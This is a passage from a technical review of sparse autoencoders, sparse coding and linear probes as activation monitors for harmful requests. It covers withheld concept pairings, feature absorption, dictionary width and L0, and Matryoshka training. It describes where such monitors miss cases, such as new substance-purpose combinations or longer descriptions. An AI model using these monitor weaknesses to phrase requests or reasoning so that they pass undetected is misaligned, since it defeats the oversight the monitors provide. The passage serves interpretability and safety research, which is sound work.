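| 2 and 3 (training) | $-\tfrac{1}{2} z_3$ | Always correct, no alarm |
| 1 and 3 (test) | $z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} z_3$ | Misses half of the true cases |

On the new pair, the alarm goes off only if $z_1$ is above $0.5 + 0.5\,z_3$. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, recall is 50% and there are no false alarms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that, throughout the family of layouts they analyse, the classifier misses cases on the new pair but never raises a false alarm.

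The AUC on the new pair is still about 0.96, so the threshold causes much of the problem, and no single value suits both pairs. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would raise recall to 87.5%, but the classifier would then wrongly flag half of the inputs in which concept 1 accompanies concept 2 at a strength below 0.5.

The activation still contains the information. Suppose $z_1 = 0.7$ and $z_3 = 0.8$. The linear score is 0.3, so the classifier misses the case. But if an input contains only two concepts and strengths can't be negative, only concepts 1 and 3 could have produced this activation. Concepts 1 and 2 would require a strength of −0.8 for concept 2, and concepts 2 and 3 would require strengths that are negative on average. Once the pair is known, two equations give both strengths exactly.

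### Represented linearly but not readable linearly

In this example the activation is a sum of the concepts' directions, so linear representation holds. Linear accessibility fails because reading concept 1 without interference requires a nonzero vector perpendicular to both $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the plane contains no such vector.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but they may also hold far more concepts. Ignoring constant factors, the number of dimensions needed to recover $m$ features with $k$ active at once is roughly

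$$k \ln\frac{m}{k} \ \text{ (non-linear)}, \qquad \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k} \ \text{ (linear)}$$

These formulas give the earlier figures of 920 and 20,000 dimensions for a million features with 100 active. The gap depends heavily on $k$. With ten active features, the figures are about 115 and 500, and linear readings fit into a typical activation's 4,096 dimensions until nearly 40 features are active. Which case applies to a real model is hard to tell, since nobody can yet count its features.

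Measuring the angles between feature directions does not settle the question either. Garg and colleagues construct activations in which nearly all the features point almost the same way, yet a linear reading can still recover each one because the vector used to read it is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can therefore differ without anything being wrong.

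### Solving a small problem for each activation

The alternative to a fixed linear reading is sparse coding, which searches for a short explanation of each activation separately. If $D$ is a matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, it looks for the latent values $h$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x - D h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

This resembles the SAE's training loss, but here the dictionary stays fixed and the search is over the values for one activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA, which works roughly like this:

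1. Set all the latent values to zero.
2. Subtract the current reconstruction from the activation, to find what is still unexplained.
3. Raise or lower each latent according to how well its direction matches the unexplained part.
4. Move every value towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.
5. Repeat, usually 100 to 300 times, using the previous change to speed up the next one.

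FISTA's first round is very similar to an SAE's encoder with tied weights, since both take a linear reading for each latent and apply a threshold. Suppose an activation contains only the direction of latent 1, and latent 2 has a similar direction. Both readings will be high. FISTA's later rounds reduce latent 2 because latent 1 already explains the activation. An SAE can't make this correction because its encoder stops after one pass.

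An SAE's encoder approximates the best sparse explanation of an activation, and training fits this approximation to the kinds of activation in its data. The approximation's error is called the amortization gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of the usual form must have such a gap even where sparse coding can solve the problem. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find an optimal explanation for every activation.

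FISTA has no encoder to train, so with a correct dictionary a new pair is no harder for it than one seen in training. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each round multiplies by the dictionary twice, so 200 rounds take about 400 times as much arithmetic as one pass through an SAE's encoder. That is a lot for a monitor that runs on every token, although the monitor could use FISTA only on suspicious cases.

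### Results with up to 10,000 concepts

The researchers varied the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, with ten active at once. FISTA had the true dictionary in one condition and learned one from the training data in another, by alternating between finding the latent values and improving the directions. The researchers also trained four kinds of SAE, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK designs. They then trained the same type of classifier on each method's output and tested it on the withheld combinations. Concept 1 was present in every test input, and its strength was above 0.5 about half of the time, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

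| Method | Accuracy with up to 500 concepts | With 10,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA, true dictionary | About 0.97 | About 0.97 |
| FISTA, learned dictionary | 0.92 | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe | 0.83 | Better than the learned dictionary |
| SAEs | No consistent advantage over the linear probe | No consistent advantage over the linear probe |

The top row shows that the task is solvable with the true dictionary, but nobody has that dictionary for a real model. The learned dictionary is the realistic comparison, and it beat the linear probe only when there were few concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the limit as 500 concepts in their results and 1,000 in their conclusion. Both are far below the millions of latents in some existing dictionaries.

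The paper also reports how well the latents tracked the true concepts, measured by pairing each concept with a latent and averaging the correlations. It again gives two figures for FISTA with the true dictionary, at least 0.95 in the results and at least 0.83 in the conclusion. Most of the SAEs scored far lower, levelling off between 0.2 and 0.5.

More training data helped FISTA much more than the SAEs. With 100 concepts, going from 100 to 1,000 training examples raised the correlation of FISTA's learned dictionary from about 0.5 to 0.98. At 1,000 examples, FISTA's accuracy on withheld combinations was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. The ReLU and TopK SAEs improved only slightly with up to 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse.

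When FISTA's learned dictionary failed at large scale, it did about equally badly on familiar and withheld combinations. The SAEs did worse on withheld combinations than on familiar ones. This is more dangerous for a monitor, because ordinary testing would reveal a dictionary that is poor everywhere but would miss one that is poor mainly on new combinations.

### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

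An SAE could fail because its decoder directions are wrong or because its encoder picks the wrong latents. To separate these causes, the researchers kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This made little difference for most SAEs. The correlation with the true concepts stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 when FISTA learned its own dictionary at smaller scales. An appendix instead reports a consistent improvement, largest on withheld combinations, but the results remained far below those with FISTA's own dictionary.

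The decoder directions explain why. With 5,000 concepts, the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its matching latent was only about 0.2 to 0.35, both for the SAEs and for FISTA's own dictionary. Correcting the lengths of the directions didn't help. The SAEs also activated the wrong latents:

| SAE, with 5,000 concepts and 10 present | Latents active | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
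| ReLU | About 120 | 0.9% |
| JumpReLU | About 300 | 0.5% |
| TopK | About 10 | 3% |

This is roughly one or two correct latents per input for ReLU and JumpReLU, and fewer than one for TopK. No encoder can do well with directions this inaccurate, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle.

That conclusion fits the large experiments better than the small ones. With 100 concepts, the encoder was the weaker part of the TopK SAE. The SAE learned nearly correct directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93, but only about half of the latents it activated were right. When FISTA used the same directions, the correlation on withheld combinations reached 0.87.

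The encoder was also a problem in the three-concept version. Adding a layer to an SAE's encoder made it almost perfect on the two training pairs, but it still represented every activation from the new pair using one of the training pairs. In the example above, it would represent a harmful request about a cleaning product as something involving the pesticide. A better encoder is therefore not enough if nothing in its training leads it to use the new pair.

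This setup is harsher than most real uses of a dictionary, because the researchers withheld the combinations from the SAE's training data as well as the classifier's. When a dictionary is trained on billions of tokens, its training data will include many pairings that a monitor's labelled examples lack. The recovery guarantee from Peng and colleagues doesn't apply to this setup, since it assumes that the data cover each combination of features.

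### What this means for supervised probes

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* overstates its results in its title. The linear probe lost accuracy on new combinations, but it did at least as well as most of the SAEs, and at large scale it beat the dictionary that FISTA learned. Even with 10,000 concepts, a supervised linear reading ranked cases well on the withheld combinations, with an AUC of about 0.93. As in the two-dimensional example, a probe can rank new cases fairly well and still miss many of them with its old threshold.

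The experiments also gave the concepts random directions. A real model learns its directions, and might keep an important concept's direction separate from the others because later layers use that concept. The linear probe for harmful intent in Gemma 2 was nearly perfect, which suggests that at least one safety-relevant concept is easy to read, although that test did not evaluate new pairings separately.

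The best evidence on withheld combinations in real models comes from images. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves two conditions that a model's activations must meet for linear probes to work on combinations they never trained on. For concepts with two possible values, each concept must add its own fixed contribution to the activation, and changing one concept must move the activation at right angles to changing any other. The proof relies on a strong assumption, that the probes make the same predictions whichever permitted training set is used. Three concepts can't meet the second condition in a plane, because a plane has at most two mutually perpendicular directions.

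They then tested image models such as CLIP and DINO on pictures that vary in properties like shape, size, colour and position. They trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Adding up a separate contribution from each concept explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the activations, so the models met the first condition only partly. Models that came closer to meeting it also did better on unseen combinations. Changing different concepts shifted the activations in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

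More varied training examples also help. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that classifiers on such models generalize reliably only after training on a diverse set of combinations. For a monitor, this suggests collecting harmful requests about many substances before collecting more examples of each. In the two-dimensional example, adding the third pair to the training data would only produce a compromise, because no linear classifier is right on all three pairs. With more dimensions, adding that pair could fix the problem.

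### Small differences on real language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied the methods to activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench. These were the average accuracies over three runs:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA, learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Linear probe | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |

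FISTA's lead over the linear probe is 0.17 percentage points on both models. On Pythia, the linear probe's results vary by about that much between runs. On Gemma, FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. The Gemma SAE beat the linear probe on a dataset of news stories, although the paper states that SAEs never did, but the difference of 0.07 points is too small to matter.

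The results show that FISTA can run with a dictionary of 16,384 latents and produce useful output. They provide no evidence about withheld combinations, because the training and test texts came from the same datasets. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts, and they leave building one to future work.

One existing test that comes close uses short biographies labeled by profession and gender. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes training a classifier on only male professors and female nurses, then testing it on all four combinations. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of split and includes a linear probe on SAE latents among its baselines.

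This test has a different purpose, however, and scores the effect of removing gender-related latents, a kind of measure that Chanin's audit found unreliable. It withholds female professors and male nurses from the classifier's labelled examples, but the dictionary's training text presumably mentions many of both. That is closer to the situation of someone building a monitor, so a similar split for purposes and substances would be valuable. It would need to report recall separately for familiar and withheld pairs.

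### Does a yellow shovel still activate the latents for a shovel?

Combinations can cause trouble even when they are familiar. *Beyond a Bag of Features*, a study from August 2026, tests what happens to a noun's latents as a description gets longer. Its authors, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, built 200 sequences that start with a noun such as "shovel" and add up to five compatible adjectives. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents fired on the noun. If $S_0$ is the set of latents that fire on the noun alone and $S_k$ the set after adding $k$ adjectives, the share of lost latents is

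$$R_k = \frac{\lvert S_0 \setminus S_k \rvert}{\lvert S_0 \rvert}$$

If a yellow shovel kept all the shovel's latents, $R_k$ would be zero. It was typically between 20% and 60%. The first adjective caused the largest loss, and losses were greater in later layers. The pattern was similar across dictionaries for eight language models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B. (In a TopK dictionary some loss is unavoidable, because a new latent can only fire if another one stops.)

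The researchers also trained SAEs on artificial activations, where the latents for a pair of features should be the latents for each feature combined. Once the dictionaries were wide enough, the match was usually between 0.8 and 1.0, where 1 is perfect. Each feature occurred independently in a fifth of the inputs, so every pair came up in training. SAEs can therefore combine features properly when their training data contain the combinations, which fits the failures on withheld pairs. But this doesn't explain the yellow shovel case, since adjectives and nouns appear together all the time in ordinary text.

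Feature absorption could explain some of the loss, if a latent for a more specific kind of shovel fired in place of the general one. The researchers doubt that it is the main cause, because dictionaries designed to reduce absorption showed the same trend. Interference between directions could also contribute. When the researchers added random latent directions to Gemma 3's activations, some layers lost a similar share of latents, but the losses didn't grow in later layers the way they had with real phrases.

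Much of the change may come from the language model itself. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. At the layer where they disappeared, most were close to zero on the noun instead of strongly negative, so the model didn't seem to be actively suppressing them. It could have used the information in earlier layers and then stopped representing it. If so, a monitor that reads several layers might detect concepts that a single-layer monitor misses.

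For a single-latent monitor, the risk depends on which latents disappear. A latent picked at random from those that fire on the bare noun would miss 20% to 60% of the longer descriptions. A person would pick one whose description matches the noun, and that latent might be more stable than average. The study gives only weak evidence on this, since automatic descriptions were only slightly less accurate for the lost latents than for those that stayed active. It also doesn't compare against a linear probe and covers only adjectives before nouns, so it can't show how often a monitor for a harmful purpose would fail when someone describes the substance in more detail.

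## Words beginning with "a": does a larger dictionary recover the general concept?

The usual view is that widening a dictionary makes it worse at representing general concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation marks in general, and states that scaling up worsens the problem. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues argued that a general latent can vanish as a dictionary grows but returns once the dictionary is large enough and can use enough latents at a time. If so, many concepts are missed because of flaws in particular dictionaries, which better training could fix.

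### When only one dictionary is efficient

Peng and colleagues assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ feature directions, with strengths that are never negative. They also assume that no weighted combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out. The inputs must be rich, meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together and their strengths vary freely.

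Under these assumptions, any dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly needs at least $K$ active latents on some inputs. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it needs at least $2K$ active on some inputs. A dictionary with exactly $M$ latents and at most $K$ active at once must consist of the features themselves. The researchers proved restricted versions of their theorems and used AI to prove the final ones. They provide proofs checked by the program Lean.

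The requirement for rich inputs rules out the shortcut in the example of colours and shapes. Every feature there had a strength of 1, so one "blue square" latent could replace separate latents for blue and square. If blue can appear at 0.9 and square at 0.3, or the other way round, no single direction reproduces both mixtures.

Leask and colleagues questioned whether a unique list of basic units exists, partly because they could break latents like the one for Einstein into parts. The theorem is compatible with their result, since a dictionary that is too small could contain latents that mix several features even if the model has a unique set of features.

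### Common features come first

Real dictionaries probably don't have room for every feature. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a "recovery principle" for a dictionary with $m$ latents, fewer than the $M$ features. It must allow $K$ active latents and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible for its width. Feature $i$ then gets a latent with nearly the right direction, which fires on nearly the right inputs, whenever

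$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain the feature, $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The proof also needs the conditions on co-occurrence and strength described earlier. A wider dictionary has a smaller $T(m)$, so it should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

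The theorem's numerical guarantee is very weak. If frequencies fall in proportion to $i^{-1.6}$, then even with $C = 1$ it would guarantee recovery of only about 60 features by a dictionary with 131,072 latents. In the proof, $C$ exceeds $10^{180}$ with just eight active features, even for the most favourable values of the other quantities. The theorem therefore describes a tendency, and evidence about real dictionaries has to come from experiments.

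Simulations with 4,096 features and eight active at once gave much better results than the bound suggests. In the main setting, about 95% of latents had a counterpart with a similar activation pattern in every larger dictionary. When the limit on active latents was far too low, activation patterns persisted less well than decoder directions, which is a concern for monitors because they depend on when a latent fires.

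The toy dictionaries that Plascencia trained reconstructed their inputs well but recovered almost nothing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the dictionaries used far more active latents than the number of features present.

### Pets, cats and dogs

Hierarchies need a separate theorem because a specific feature never occurs without its general one. Peng and colleagues consider families with one general feature and two specific ones. The general feature appears only in combination, always with exactly one of the specific features. The theorem assumes that each specific feature has a reasonable chance of being the one present and that the strengths again vary freely. If the family is also common enough, the dictionary has a separate latent for each of the three features, and each latent fires on almost exactly the inputs that contain its feature.

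Their example is a family with the features "pet", "cat" and "dog". Suppose the directions are perpendicular, every strength is 1, and cats and dogs are equally common:

| Latents available | What they represent | Values for a cat | Values for a dog | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Mostly pet, with some cat and dog | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| Two | Pet + cat; pet + dog | 1.41; 0 | 0; 1.41 | 0 |
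| Three | Pet; cat; dog | 1; 1; 0 | 1; 0; 1 | 0 |

A single latent reconstructs the activations poorly but detects every pet. With two latents, reconstruction is perfect, but the best latent for "pet" detects only half of the pets. With a third latent, the dictionary can represent "pet" separately.

However, nothing in this version of the example rewards the dictionary for using the third latent. The error is already zero with two, and separating "pet" from "cat" doubles the number of active latents. The benefit appears when the strengths vary. If "pet" and "cat" vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best single direction for cats leaves an average squared error of

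$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z_{\text{pet}} - z_{\text{cat}})^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

This is an eighth of the total squared strength. Separate latents for "pet" and "cat" reduce the error to zero, but only if both can fire at once. The dictionary therefore needs a sufficient L0 as well as sufficient width.

### The latent for "a" disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues looked for this pattern in two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts by meaning. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors from each model.

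The spelling test used 200,000 common English words, each embedded separately. Half of the words were used to choose the latent and threshold with the best F1 for words starting with "a", and the other half were used for testing. The table shows the share of words in each of four groups that the chosen latent caught, using the Gemini model. The last column averages the groups, weighted by their number of test words (1,157 in total).

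| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% | 37% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 96% |

In the middle dictionary, other latents have replaced the general one for many of the words. One detects 87% of the "ab" words and almost none in the other groups, and "ap" and "as" have similar latents. The "ah" group is the smallest, with 70 test words, and has no good latent of its own, but the general latent still detects all of them. This matches the prediction, based on the arithmetic of absorption, that a general latent would keep working for cases too rare to have their own latents.

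The largest dictionary has both kinds of latent. Its "ab" latent catches 75% of the "ab" words and its general latent catches 95%, so the two must fire together on most of those words.

The decoder directions changed in a similar way. In the middle dictionary, the "ab" latent was a mixture of "ab" and "a", like the latent for pet and cat. The researchers measured this by using the largest dictionary's directions as stand-ins for the true features, so the comparison can't show that those directions are basic. Better evidence is that the median cosine similarity between latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, as expected if the specific latents no longer contain a shared "a" direction.

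Some other letters showed the same fall and rise. The researchers also tested places and species at several levels, such as country and continent. At every level, average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths.

For the geography result, the researchers had to embed a question, such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary had a latent that reliably detected the continent from the city's name alone. Either the embedding of a bare name contains little information about the continent, or the dictionaries fail to isolate that information. A linear probe could help distinguish these explanations.

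In the largest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues also found 114,762 pairs in which a general latent usually fires when a more specific one does. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The jazz latent therefore fires on most texts that activate the Coltrane latent, just as a physicist latent used in a monitor should fire on most texts about Einstein. But a search for latents that fire together can't show how many general latents fail to fire on other entities because more specific latents have absorbed them.

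### Was the dictionary too small or too sparse?

The dictionary that recovered "a" was 64 times as wide as the one that lost it, but it also had four times as many active latents. Peng and colleagues used 32 active latents at widths up to 4,096, 64 at the next three widths, and 128 at the two largest.

They then retrained the dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, allowing 128 to be active in each, and the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. This fits the pet example. It also suggests that a looser limit may prevent at least some absorption, a question left open by the toy experiment with 12 features, where the limit was slightly below the average number of features present.

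The control also weakens the case that greater width brought the general latent back. The researchers did not train the largest dictionary with only 32 active latents, so the return could be due entirely to the higher L0. They also did not retrain the dictionary with 2,048 latents, where the table shows the dip. The result is still encouraging for someone building a monitor, because raising L0 takes much less compute than making a dictionary 64 times wider.

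### How many latents persist in larger dictionaries

If small dictionaries already contain some of the model's real features, larger ones should keep them. Peng and colleagues counted a latent as persistent if its direction had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% persisted for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nvidia model. When they matched latents by activation pattern instead, with a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 60% and 66%.

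A cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. The latent for pet and cat has a cosine of 0.71 with a pure "pet" direction, so the two would count as a match even though the mixed latent misses every dog. Activation patterns are more informative for a monitor, although a latent with a correlation of 0.7 can still miss cases.

More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents, which contain more rare ones, the share of persistent directions fell to 49% and 39%. Retraining the Gemini dictionary of that size with a different random seed reproduced only 54% of its directions. The training run may therefore partly determine whether a rare concept has a usable latent.

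### Why Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend

In Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. This may differ from the result for embeddings because an embedding summarises a finished text, while an activation inside Gemma 2 also has to help predict the next word. Peng and colleagues list internal activations as a natural next test.

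L0 could also explain much of the difference. Absorption in Gemma 2 was worst in the sparsest dictionaries, and a wider dictionary that remains too sparse has more room for mixed latents. The Gemma results could then be the downward part of the curve, before the general latents return. But Tian and colleagues found that latents kept becoming less sensitive as dictionaries grew to a million latents. If general latents do return in Gemma 2, they may require an even wider dictionary or a higher L0.

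The theories also make different assumptions about strength. Suppose feature 1 is general and feature 2 is specific. For any number $\lambda$,

$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1)$$

The right-hand side describes two latents that rebuild the same activation. With $\lambda = -1$, the general latent has the value $z_1 - z_2$ and the specific latent's direction becomes $a_1 + a_2$, which is absorption. In the four-feature toy model, both strengths were 1, so the general latent's value was zero.

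Peng and colleagues instead allow the specific feature to be stronger than the general one. If $z_1 = 0.4$ and $z_2 = 0.9$, absorption would require a latent value of −0.5, but latents can't be negative. Since any ratio of strengths can occur, every negative $\lambda$ fails on some inputs. With $\lambda$ at zero or above, the general latent fires whenever its feature is present. Their theorem therefore excludes exact absorption partly by assumption. The assumption is plausible for some safety concepts. For example, a text might name a nerve agent clearly but only hint at its use as a weapon. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds generally inside language models.

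How training enforces sparsity may also matter. Dorrell analyses dictionaries with an L1 penalty and is much less hopeful that greater width helps. As with colours and shapes, one latent for a combination incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for its parts, so a sufficiently wide dictionary can lower its penalty by adding ever more specific latents. In the limit, each input activates at most one latent, inputs share a latent only if they differ just in strength, and general latents never return. A dictionary with 131,072 latents and 90 million inputs is far from that limit, but under an L1 penalty, a general latent is unstable beside a specific one at any width.

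TopK training, which Peng and colleagues used, limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their activity. If the limit leaves room for both latents, the dictionary can use both without penalty. Widening a TopK dictionary while raising its limit might thus recover a general concept that a wider L1 dictionary would continue to split. The Gemma Scope dictionaries penalise the number of active latents, so replacing two latents with one reduces the penalty there too.

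### What happens when L0 is wrong

Besides their toy experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a proof that too low an L0 makes training move away from the correct features. As in feature hedging, when only one latent can fire on a pair of features, turning it towards the second feature reduces the error. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and strengths of 1, and the first occurs alone in 40% of inputs and with the second in another 40%. Turning the latent by about 32 degrees then lowers the expected squared error from 0.40 to 0.15.

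Too high an L0 also mixes features, but it seems less harmful than too low an L0. In the toy model with 50 features, too low an L0 affected every latent, while many latents were still correct when it was too high. Lowering the L0 from a high value to the right one during training recovered the correct features, but raising it from too low a value did not fully recover them.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, because latents that mix the same features tend to have similar directions. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few latents also performed best near that value. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. The method is better at identifying values that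 are too low than at finding an exact optimum, since the curve for Gemma 2 was nearly flat over a long range.

The letter latents in Gemma 2 did best on average at a lower L0 of 25 to 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also show that narrower dictionaries should generally have a lower L0, because they represent fewer features. The persistence results fit this advice. Allowing 128 active latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries lowered the share of persistent directions from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for the Nvidia model. The same change removed the dip for "a". Someone tuning a dictionary for one safety concept would therefore need labelled examples of that concept, because choosing by a general quality score might give the wrong setting.

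### What the theory offers for a rare safety attribute

An attribute that occurs with many entities is more common than any of its combinations. In the earlier example, a chemical appeared once in a million tokens and its harmful use once in 20 million. If 200 chemicals follow this pattern, the harmful purpose appears once in 100,000 tokens. If the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet also applied here, a dictionary would need about 100,000 working latents to have an even chance of representing the purpose, and about 20 million to have the same chance of representing a given combination. The general latent should then appear in much smaller dictionaries than the composed ones.

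The advantage disappears if harmful purposes are much rarer. If only one mention in 10,000 is harmful, the purpose appears once in 50 million tokens, and the dictionary would represent every chemical before it represented the purpose. The theory gives no guarantee for a feature this rare.

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text and found that between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in the other dictionary. Latents that were common in both collections were the most likely to match. The choice of data therefore affects which features get latents, which gives some support for adding relevant text to the training data. However, a short round of training on such text did not significantly help Smith and colleagues.

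The experiments on letters, places and species all concern attributes that the entity implies. A harmful purpose would need a separate test that pairs the same purpose with many substances and varies dictionary width and L0 independently.

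## Matryoshka dictionaries: changing the training to keep general latents

A wider dictionary with a higher L0 may recover a general latent, but the training loss can still be lower when that latent stays inactive. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the loss to train several dictionaries nested inside one another. This reduced absorption on first letters from 0.49 to 0.05.

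### How the nested loss works

Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents also form a small dictionary of their own, the first 6,144 form a larger one, and the next two sizes are 14,336 and 30,720. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it, and the loss adds up the five errors:

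$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert\, x - c - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \,\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of five sizes. A small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing. BatchTopK controls sparsity by keeping only the largest latent values in each batch of tokens. This sets the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary between tokens.

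A latent has only one value on each token, and every dictionary that contains the latent uses that value. If a general latent stays silent because a later, more specific latent covers for it, the full reconstruction is unaffected but the smaller ones get worse. The toy example with four features shows how much this matters. Suppose the small dictionary contains only latent 0 and the large one contains latents 0 and 1:

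| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of latent values (L1) | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, latent 0 only | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Absorption still lowers the L1 by 0.03, but it now adds 0.05 to the error. It would lower the total loss only if the penalty strength $\lambda$ were above about 1.7, and Chanin and colleagues used 0.00003.

The nested loss should also discourage composed latents. With 100 substances and 20 purposes, an inner dictionary of 120 latents could represent every substance and purpose separately, but only 6% of the 2,000 combinations. Training may therefore keep a separate latent for a contextual attribute such as a harmful purpose, provided the purpose is common enough to be included in an inner dictionary.

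That condition may often fail. The nested loss protects a general latent only from latents in later groups. More than half of the 65,536 latents are in the last group, and among those the loss is the same as in an ordinary dictionary. If the latents for a rare purpose and for the substances it accompanies are all in that group, the nested loss doesn't stop one from absorbing another.

The inner dictionaries also have too few latents, which causes feature hedging. In the toy example, total error is lowest when latent 0 turns about 7 degrees towards feature 1, compared with 13 degrees for a dictionary with only one latent. Latent 0 then contains about an eighth as much of feature 1 as of feature 0. It still fires whenever feature 0 is present, so a monitor for feature 0 loses no recall.

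Bussmann and colleagues also varied the loss, and the results support this account. When they gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, or used three sizes instead of five, absorption increased and reconstruction improved. With ten sizes, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the language model did noticeably worse when it ran on the reconstructed activations, and descriptions of the latents became less accurate.

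### Scores against ordinary dictionaries

One of their examples involves an attribute that a name can imply, being female. They trained ordinary dictionaries on a small model that had learned from children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and also a latent for female names that fired on both.

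On Gemma 2 2B, they compared the design with ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries of the same width. With an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Reconstruction is therefore only slightly worse, and at a higher L0 the language model works about equally well with either reconstruction. Matryoshka training takes about 50% longer. The latents also share less structure with one another. Meta-SAEs trained on the decoder directions explained 55% of the variance for the largest BatchTopK dictionary and 42% for the Matryoshka one. Since 42% is still a lot, many Matryoshka latents can probably be broken down further.

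The results on disentanglement and probing are less clear. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design did best on five of SAEBench's eight tests when L0 was between 40 and 200, but often lost this lead at a higher L0. Two of those five tests involve removing latents, and Chanin later audited them and found both unreliable. On one of the two, the advantage also didn't appear in the smaller model Pythia-160M. RAVEL held up better in Chanin's audit.

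Probing is closest to what a monitor does. Bussmann and colleagues picked the best latent for each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, and the Matryoshka dictionaries beat the ordinary BatchTopK ones at every sparsity level. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that the designs scored similarly, and that the best single latents came from the original ReLU design with an L0 above 200. A single-latent monitor might therefore gain as much from a higher L0 as from a newer design.

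Chanin's audit also helps show which differences are large enough to trust. On the most reliable test, which used the 113 datasets, the best single latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary had an average accuracy of 76.3%, and repeating the test changed this by only about 0.1 percentage points. But when Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs three times each, only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the designs. On several others, a different design scored best in each round of training. The drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is too large to dismiss as variation between training runs, although the audit did not cover the absorption score.

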